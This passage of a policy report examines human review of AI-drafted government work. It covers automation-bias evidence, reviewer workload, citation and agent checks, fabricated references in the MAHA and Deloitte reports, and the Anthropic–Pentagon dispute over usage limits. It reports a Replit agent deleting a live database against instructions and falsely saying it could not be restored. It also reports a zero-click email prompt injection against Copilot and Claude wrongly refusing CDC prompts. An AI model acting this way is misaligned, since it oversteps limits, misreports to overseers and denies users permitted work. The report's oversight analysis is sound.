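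Results can be better in real work than in these tests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients' cases for specialists. The researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and so found no sign that doctors were copying its assessments. The doctors took histories and examined patients themselves, so they had information that did not come from the chatbot. A desk officer who reads only the AI's summary of forty cables has no such independent information.

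### When the AI outperforms its reviewer

A reviewer can also make a good output worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most government review.

People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for sample size. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54).

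Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. The AI was equally accurate on both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment, while those who are bad at it override the AI when they shouldn't.

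Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), so the average person with AI scored higher than about 70% of those without it. They again did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed that comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. The overall pattern is more credible because it matches the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

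Doctors have shown the same pattern with a language model. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those with access to a model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but the physicians who had access made little use of its better answers.

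Where an office can measure performance, as with translation, this evidence supports keeping the AI's output unless the reviewer can point to a specific mistake. The office should also record each change a reviewer makes and check later whether the change improved the result.

The same rule would be dangerous for policy advice, because nobody can show that the AI is better at it. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that AI tools outperformed human planners at drawing up courses of action in a US Air Force experiment. But that is only one of 13 steps in making a plan a force can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use. A model may likewise have more information than the economist about gallium refining but less about what the minister promised the manufacturers last week.

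Dividing the work is more promising than asking the economist to redo all of it. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although the comparison can't show that the division caused the improvement. She could leave the arithmetic to software and concentrate on whether the paper answers the minister's question, which options are missing, and what would happen if the main assumption were wrong.

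Asking the model to explain its advice is a less reliable solution. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no effect of explanations on how much people gained from AI, but their later work found that people gained more when the AI gave explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation also comes from the same model as the advice, so it can't replace a source that the reviewer reads for herself.

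### Can a review requirement do harm?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and guidance documents from around the world. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, since they defer to wrong outputs and often override correct ones. London police, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be right about three times as often as they were.

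Green's more important claim is that the requirement makes flawed systems easier to adopt. A legislature that would never let an unreliable algorithm decide criminal sentences may accept it once a judge is in charge. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS if they kept their discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that may only confirm what the judge would have done anyway is pointless. The American "principal basis" guidance on hiring has the same problem, because it treats an AI summary as safe when the official would have reached the same result without it.

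With a human review requirement, an agency's leaders can also take credit for buying a system that works and blame the clerk who approved the output when it fails, even though the clerk did not choose the system, the deadline or the number of cases. Green would instead make agencies publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned review works, and get public approval before using the algorithm.

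The best reply is that review can be worth having even if it is unreliable. A reviewer who catches half of the serious errors halves the expected harm. People with AI also do better on average than people alone. Much of Green's evidence concerns scores for defendants and welfare claimants, which give an official little to examine, whereas an economist can open the sources behind a gallium paper. EDPS shares many of Green's doubts but concludes that oversight can work if an organisation structures it carefully.

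Human review can be a useful extra precaution when a use of AI would be acceptable without it, but it can't justify an otherwise unacceptable use if nobody has measured how many errors reviewers catch. For example, if a ministry would let a model propose tariff rates only with a reviewer, it is relying on that reviewer to catch enough of the model's errors, and it needs evidence that the reviewer does.

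The ministry could measure the share of errors reviewers catch by planting 40 known errors in drafts over three months. It would tell reviewers in general terms that it does this, and remove any planted error they miss before the draft goes further. If they caught 30, the catch rate would be 75%, with a plausible range of about 60% to 86%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the true rate could be lower, but a low result would still justify withdrawing the permission.

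### Fixed hours and more drafts

Reviewers who perform well in a test may do much worse when AI gives them many more drafts to review. Suppose five officials each have 20 hours a week for review, or 6,000 minutes in total. Reading a draft takes six minutes, and checking one source takes eight. One draft in 20 contains a serious error. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Drafts a week | Minutes per draft | What fits in that time | Errors caught | Drafts with a missed error, per week |
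|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 120 | Reading it and checking 14 sources | 90% | 0.25 |
| 200 | 30 | Reading it and checking three sources | 70% | 3 |
| 600 | 10 | Reading it | 30% | 21 |
| 2,000 | 3 | Reading half of it | 5% | 95 |

The number of drafts rises 40-fold and the number of missed errors 380-fold, even though the model is no less accurate than before. The Pentagon has reported a 40-fold gain in speed for its reports to Congress. Nobody in this office has broken a rule, and every draft still has a reviewer's name on it.

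In military targeting, AI can quickly increase the number of targets people have to review. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. One officer with 2,000 working hours a year could spend 20 hours on each of the 100 targets, but less than seven minutes on each of the AI's 18,250. Early press reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve each target from an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong, and attribute the results to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

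A ministry can protect review time by setting a minimum number of minutes per draft, which also limits how many drafts it can accept. At 30 minutes each, the five officials can review 200 a week. If the ministry insists on 2,000, the officials could spend 30 minutes on each of the 100 drafts with the highest stakes and on each of 100 chosen at random from the other 1,900. Most errors in those 1,900 would go uncaught, but the ministry could use the sample to estimate how common they are and decide whether to keep producing those drafts.

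### Five forms of review

The time a review takes also depends on its form. The table shows five forms of review applied to a ten-page AI draft on the gallium case, with rough estimates of the staff time each one adds.

| Form of review | Good at catching | Likely to miss | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reader | False facts in her own field | Missing options, and mistakes she would make herself | 1 hour |
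| Two independent readers | One reader's lapses or gaps in knowledge | Anything the draft omits that neither reader knows about | 2 hours |
| An official view recorded first | Missing options, and the pull of the AI's number | Mistakes the official already believed | 30 minutes |
| An assigned critic | Weak reasoning and untested assumptions | False facts that sound plausible | 2 hours |
| Sign-off at a higher rank | Conflicts with other policies, and risks the government won't accept | Errors of detail | 10 minutes, plus the wait |

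A single reader suits routine work with a clear right answer, such as a translated cable. A second reader helps most if the two know different things and don't see each other's comments. If each misses 40% of serious errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 16% of them. With a modest correlation of 0.3 between their mistakes, that rises to 23%. A metals economist and a trade lawyer should therefore catch more errors than two metals economists, at the same cost.

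An official who writes down her own view before she opens the draft can compare the two. The cadets had to do this, which may be one reason they resisted bad advice. But the AI's recommendation can still outweigh her view. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts about municipal tasks, saw AI advice, and then forecast again. When they saw advice from two AI systems, they gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. If an official did the same after writing down a tariff of 10% and seeing two models recommend 34%, she would settle on about 26%. Her note is still useful because her superior can see how far she moved and ask her why.

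The critic's job is to argue that the draft is wrong. She might ask why a retaliatory tariff would make the other government back down when that government could restrict a second metal instead. This form of review suits advice that nobody can test against a known answer. It works badly if everyone treats her objections as a performance, so the drafting team should have to answer her main objection in writing.

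Sign-off by a more senior official adds little knowledge of the subject, and an official who assumes that the staff have checked everything may read less carefully than they did. But a director has the authority to refuse a paper that a junior economist would be afraid to stop, and she can see when it contradicts what another department is doing. Senior sign-off also partly answers Green's complaint about blame, provided that the person who signs controls the staff's deadlines and workload.

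For a retaliatory tariff, a ministry could reasonably use all five, which would take less than six hours of staff time. Using them all on every draft would recreate the overload shown in the table of drafts and minutes.

### Review in a crisis

Suppose a rival tests a missile at six in the morning and the government must respond by noon. Before anyone opens the AI draft, the duty officer spends ten minutes writing down what she would do. Two analysts then read the draft separately for half an hour, and a critic spends twenty minutes attacking its main recommendation. These steps take one of the six hours, because the analysts work at the same time. The minister has to approve the response anyway. The process requires four people on call who know the subject, which a ministry has to arrange in advance.

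Half an hour is too short for a thorough source check, so the analysts should spend it on the few facts that would change the response, such as where the missile landed. For each fact, they should read the original report, not the model's summary.

It is unclear how much the deadline itself weakens review. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task. Stress can also lead people to reject a correct output, as happened on the Vincennes. A ministry can find out how its own staff behave by running the one-hour process as an exercise, using both correct and incorrect AI drafts.

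If the deadline is ten minutes, reviewers only have time to read the draft, and even the duty officer's note would take up all ten minutes. Officials would do better to start from responses they wrote and debated before the crisis, and to use AI only for tasks that someone can check at a glance, such as finding the right page of the plan.

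## Checks built around the model

Scaffolding can remove many errors before a draft reaches a reviewer, and it leaves evidence that helps investigators trace the errors that get through. The table lists ten checks in roughly the order a document goes through them.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the agency's own tasks | Past cases with known answers | An error rate for each task | Situations unlike the past cases |
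| Limits on data and actions | A list of permitted files and tools | Refused requests | Mistakes made within the limits |
| Answers tied to sources | A question and a set of documents | Claims with citations | Documents the search didn't find |
| Citation and calculation checks | Every reference and number | A list of failures | Omissions and poor choices of method |
| Repeated runs and rewordings | One question, asked several ways | The spread of answers | Mistakes the model makes every time |
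| Comparison across models | The same question, put to a second model | Points of disagreement | Mistakes both models make |
| A label | The drafting history | A statement of what AI wrote | Whether any of it is true |
| A stored record | Prompts, outputs and edits | A file investigators can search | Work done outside the tool |
| Incident reports | Errors and near misses | Patterns across offices | Errors nobody notices |
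| A means of stopping | A decision to suspend the system | No access, and a manual fallback | Documents already sent |

### Before anyone asks a question

A sanctions office could test a model on 100 closed cases by comparing its findings on who owned each company with what investigators established. Some of the cases should be newer than the model's training data, since the model may otherwise repeat outcomes contained in that data.

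The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon test models on its own tasks before awarding a contract, and keep testing them in use because their performance can deteriorate. The memo also recommends testing people and AI together. In an air-combat programme it describes, expert pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, which shows how a model that passes tests on its own can still fail in use.

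A model's access to data should match the permissions of the person using it, or a summary could reveal a secret to someone without clearance. Limiting access also protects against instructions that outsiders hide in documents, because a model can't leak confidential files it can't open. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract internal data by sending one email, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw. Limits can also cause omissions, though, and a well-sourced draft may still be wrong if the model couldn't open the decisive cable. The system should list the files it couldn't open, unless their existence is also secret.

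### Sources that exist but don't support the claim

Models often invent references. The ten models tested in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) had fabrication rates from 11.4% to 56.8%. The usual remedy is to have the system search a set of documents, then have the model write from the results and cite them. *HalluHard* (2026) reports that web search greatly reduces invented references, but that models still have trouble keeping to what their sources support.

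In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured that problem by giving 130 research questions to 14 models that could search the web. Among the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the sources were on the right subject, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. More searching lowered the share of supported claims. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 79% when the model could make only two searches or page requests to 17% when it could make 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%.

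The true rates may be higher, because the method applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some the source may not have been meant to support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) separates partial support from none. Of 4,649 real citations in answers to biomedical questions, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. So many of the failures were overstatements, which are harder to spot than a missing source.

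Software can check whether a web page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten AI systems didn't work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. When GPT-5.1 had a tool to test its own links, its share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged. An office should therefore have software block any draft with a dead link rather than rely on the model to act on a warning.

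Software is worse at judging whether a source supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models on this task using F1, a score that penalizes both missed and false approvals and is 1 for a perfect checker. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.75, too close together to rank reliably. For a high-stakes paper, a person still has to read the cited passages.

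Ordinary software can redo the calculations, but this catches only arithmetic errors. Redoing the calculations would not have exposed the problem in the April 2025 tariff formula, but a citation check could have caught its misused value of 0.25.

### Asking again, and asking another model

Asking a model the same question several times helps to expose invented sources. *GhostCite* (2026) measured how consistently 13 models repeated their citations across runs. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for its valid citations and 0.04 for its invented ones, and the other 12 models also repeated valid citations more consistently. A reference that appears in only one of ten runs therefore deserves suspicion.

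A model can also repeat the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and maths questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science results, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and newer models know more science, so the 48% is out of date. But a model still draws on the same knowledge each time it is asked, so a consistent answer may just be a repeated mistake.

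A better rewording is to ask about the opposite. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge a claim and its opposite separately. In a sanctions case, an official could ask whether a state oil company owns at least half of a shipping firm, and then whether it owns less than half. If the model answers yes to both, she knows one answer is wrong, even if she doesn't know which. The check doesn't catch a model that gets both answers wrong.

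Comparing several models adds less than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, a task close to checking a claim against its source. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and on two other datasets the best model beat the panel. Chen likewise found that combining models rarely beat the best one. Models also failed together more often when questions didn't come with answer choices, and policy questions usually don't. Every model failed on 12.7% of graduate science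 questions asked without answer choices.

Knowing where models disagree is more useful than taking their majority vote. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of those. The majority answer was wrong on 280 items in all, so at least one model had given a different answer in about 90% of those errors. An official who examined every disagreement could have caught most of them, but would have had to examine 681 items. Comparing models is therefore better suited to the few claims on which a decision depends than to every sentence in a paper.

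### After the draft

A useful label specifies what AI did and what people did, so that a minister knows where to be careful. An example is "AI drafted sections 2 and 4, analysts checked all 40 citations, and the recommendation is the desk officer's own." She would learn almost nothing from "AI was used in preparing this paper."

The record should include the model's version, the prompts, the documents it retrieved, its outputs and each later edit, since repeating a question may not reproduce the answer. The record of a sanctions paper is as sensitive as the paper, so it needs the same protection. If officials think every clumsy prompt will become public, some will use a private chatbot, which leaves the ministry with no record.

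*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends that the US government rehearse its response to AI incidents and set up a way to review them afterwards. The paper focuses mainly on threats to national security, but small errors need reporting too. If one office finds an invented court case in a draft, every office using that model should hear about it the same day.

Someone must also have the power to suspend the system without approval from the office that depends on it. Staff need a manual way to continue the work, and they should practise it. If the system was faulty, they can use the stored record to find and recall documents it helped to write.

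### The missing studies in the MAHA report

In May 2025 the White House published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on the causes of chronic illness in children, written by a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* reported that seven of the report's sources did not appear to exist. The reporters had asked the listed authors, looked through the journals' contents pages and searched for the exact titles. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, told them she had not written the study on teenage anxiety listed under her name.

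*White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a Washington Post analysis republished by the Daily Herald, counted 522 footnotes and at least 21 dead links in the report. Some web addresses contained "oaicite", a marker left by OpenAI's tools. The marker shows that someone used such a tool to collect some of the sources, but it doesn't prove that AI invented the missing studies. The White House blamed "formatting issues".

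Looking up every title would have caught all seven missing studies. Checking the links would not have been enough, because more than half of the footnotes had none. One person could have looked up all 522 sources in about 44 hours, at five minutes each.

Other sources were real, but the report had misread them. It cited a study of college students as evidence about children's sleep. The administration changed at least 18 citations after the story appeared, but NOTUS found that some of the replacements didn't support their claims either. Pim Cuijpers pointed out that his study, newly cited on psychiatric treatment for children, covered only adults. Checking that a source exists won't catch these errors, so someone has to read it. The commission kept its claims and looked for new sources to fit them, when it should have withdrawn each claim until someone found evidence for it.

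### The invented books in Deloitte's report

Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said its staff had used AI at the end of the review to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Shortening the summary is level 2 on the scale of AI roles and working on the citations is level 1, the two levels that look safest.

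The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote. It also quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed errors and alerted the media.

Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that three days before the report's final date, an official listed several broken links among its "formatting issues". Repairing links would not have exposed the invented books, because their footnotes had none. After the press enquiries, the department checked the citations one by one and marked each as accurate or in need of review. The same check in July would have caught the books before publication. An easier check would have been to use software to compare the formatted citations with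 the full source list Deloitte had given the AI, and flag any title that was not on it.

Deloitte had people review the AI's output, and they corrected some errors but missed others. In September the firm said this review had followed its policies. But in October its chief executive apologised and wrote in a letter that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

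A proper label would have told the department where to look. In a second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), a deputy secretary complains that Deloitte had not told the department that AI caused the errors, and asks for A$97,587 back. Deloitte refunded the money and added a disclosure to the corrected report, but in its letter about the changes it mentioned only the AI tool that the department had approved for analysing computer code, not the tools behind the errors. The online notice for the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes".

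Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings. This is plausible for the analysis of the code, but the department still had to check the references before it could rely on the rest of the report. A ministry should therefore check any citations that AI has handled, even if it only formatted them.

### When an agent can act

An agent's mistake may take effect before anyone sees it, and errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 82% of the time. Real agents may do worse as they go on, since *HalluHard* found that models made more things up later in conversations when the task required citations.

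In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes without permission. It also wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Because an agent cannot be relied on to follow instructions, the limits have to be built into the systems it uses, so that a forbidden action fails whatever the agent tries.

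Suppose a trade ministry lets an AI agent update tariff rates in the customs system. The ministry would first test the agent on a copy of that system, then give it an account that can read the tariff tables and propose changes but not apply them. Other software would reject any rate that differs from the signed order. An official would approve the exact list of changes, because a summary such as "update the gallium rates" could hide a wrong rate. The system would keep the old rates so that staff could restore them within minutes. For minor actions, such as booking rooms, a daily limit and a record of the agent's actions would be enough.

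Stopping an agent is also harder than closing a chatbot. If the agent has sent instructions to 30 of 60 embassies, cutting it off leaves half of them with the wrong orders or none. The ministry needs a list of the actions the agent completed and someone assigned to finish the task or reverse those actions.

### A sanctions paper, from start to finish

Suppose a sanctions office has a week to advise its minister on a shipping firm that may be carrying oil for a sanctioned state company. The country follows the American rule that sanctions on an owner automatically cover any firm in which that owner holds at least a 50% stake. A model drafts a 12-page paper with 40 citations and four options. The paper takes eight staff hours with AI and would take 30 without it. These numbers are invented.

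| Check | What happens to the paper | Staff minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tests | They showed that the model misses indirect owners, so an analyst traces those by hand | 15 |
| Limits | The model couldn't open one intelligence report, so the analyst adds its findings | 10 |
| Source-based drafting | Two claims have no source, and she deletes them | 10 |
| Citations and calculations | The company register gives the state company's stake as 45%, not 54% | 210 |
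| Ten reworded runs | Six recommend freezing the firm's assets and four a narrower ban, so she removes the recommendation | 20 |
| A second model | It points out that one of the firm's ships supplies a hospital on an island | 20 |
| Label | The cover states what AI drafted and what staff checked | 5 |
| Record | The system saves everything automatically | 0 |
| Incident report | The office reports the wrong ownership figure | 10 |
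| Means of stopping | This is the paper's share of a regular drill | 5 |

The checks take 305 minutes, or about five hours. This includes 15 minutes for testing, which is one paper's share of 50 hours spread over 200 papers. The most valuable discovery is the mistake in the ownership figure. At 54%, the firm would already be under sanctions, while at 45% the minister needs evidence against the firm itself. Asking the model again might not have revealed the mistake, because it could have misread the register the same way again.

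No check has shown that sanctions would work, so the minister still needs reviewers who can judge whether they would. Those reviewers can now spend their time on that question instead of checking footnotes.

### Do the checks cancel the time saved?

In this example, the AI saves 22 hours of drafting and the checks take five, so about three-quarters of the saving remains. Human review would take time with or without AI. The remaining saving depends heavily on the number of citations. If each one takes five minutes to check, the saving disappears at about 243 citations, so a ministry that wants to save time should ask for fewer and better sources.

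Checking only a sample of citations is a weak safeguard for a single paper. If four of a paper's 40 citations are wrong, a random check of ten will miss all four about 30% of the time. Sampling is better suited to estimating how reliable an office's papers are overall.

When a model saves an agency many hours, the agency can use some of them for checks. The Pentagon, for example, could use 40 of the 195 hours it saves on a report to Congress to check 480 citations, and would still save 155 hours.

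The objection is strongest for summaries. To be sure that a summary of forty cables has left out nothing important, someone has to read all forty. At five minutes each, that takes 200 minutes, which is all the time the summary was meant to save. For a routine briefing, the ministry can accept a few omissions and skip the full check. When the stakes are high, the desk officer should read the cables herself and then ask the model what she has missed, which may improve the briefing but won't save any time.

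## Who sets the limits and whether they hold

Checks take time, so an office with a deadline will be tempted to drop them unless someone else can insist on them. The executive, the legislature, the courts or the company that makes the model could set the limits. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over which of them could decide how the military uses Anthropic's language model, Claude, and two courts reached opposite results.

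### Four possible authors

| Author | What it can see | What it can enforce | Why people might accept its rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Its own prompts, files and decisions, including secret ones | Orders to staff, budgets and contracts | An elected leader answers for it |
| Legislature | What agencies report and hearings uncover | Laws and spending limits | Voters choose its members |
| Courts | The evidence in a case that someone brings | Binding orders, usually after the event | Judges are independent and apply existing law |
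| AI company | How the model behaves in tests, but often not how officials use it | Contract terms, the model's training and a refusal to sell | It may choose what it sells |

Only the executive can routinely stop a bad draft before it reaches the minister. But it also judges its own work and can cancel its own rules, as it did with the 2024 national security framework after less than 20 months.

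A law is harder to cancel, but legislatures are slow and depend on what others tell them. The US Congress may now be told less. On 20 November 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Contractors must also withhold communications that officials decide are covered by executive privilege. A committee that asked an AI company how a department uses its model could therefore get an incomplete answer.

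Courts can review a decision only if someone brings a case. A firm knows when it has lost a permit, but a town doesn't know that it would have benefited from an option a model left out. Lawsuits can, however, give plaintiffs access to government records. Anthropic saw the documents behind the Pentagon's decision against it only after it sued.

AI companies know the most about how their models fail, but they are unelected and may know almost nothing about how officials use the models. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and its limits on military use were only promises in a contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) argues that company "red lines" without enforceable safeguards mostly serve as signals.

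### The two limits Anthropic kept

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

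In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" (also reported as "all lawful purposes"). Anthropic gave up all but two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered an "any lawful use" clause for every AI contract in the department.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. The Federation of American Scientists explains that an agency can legally buy many separate data sets on Americans, and that a model can then combine them to infer whom people know or what they intend.

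The Pentagon's main argument was about control. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. If so, his objection is serious, because an officer in a crisis shouldn't have to telephone a supplier. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policy. Amodei said publicly that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

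Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked the complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the use.

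Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential to it in the second. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company could not agree "in good conscience". He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

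The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's true aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and in early March he issued formal designations under two different laws.

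A single company's limits have little effect if its competitors don't share them. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Anthropic's two remaining limits also covered very little policy work. Under them, an officer could still have asked Claude how to respond to a missile test, and an economist could have asked it for a tariff rate.

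### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington over the other. In March, the California judge, Rita Lin (2026), temporarily blocked the government's actions but noted that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the second designation. The court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

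In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and misused a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael. Two days after writing it, he emailed Amodei about a possible contract and said "we are very close here". The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models and relied on its distrust of the company.

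On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and Katsas wrote that the department could not use systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations. He also rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

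Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The two rulings disagree more about the law than the facts. Anthropic can't switch off a model the Pentagon is already running, but it could train the next one to refuse more requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US public health agency, the CDC, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon tests each new version before approving it, which should reveal broad refusals but could miss rare ones. It could respond by keeping the tested version and having a second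 supplier ready. Katsas held that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

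The designation under the 2018 law remained in force in December 2026, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain. Judge Lin's ruling had set aside the other designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Curi (2026) writes in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration is divided over the company.

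The two courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that refuses to let its AI run autonomous weapons or surveillance programmes, not on whether AI should run them.

### NSPM-11's answer

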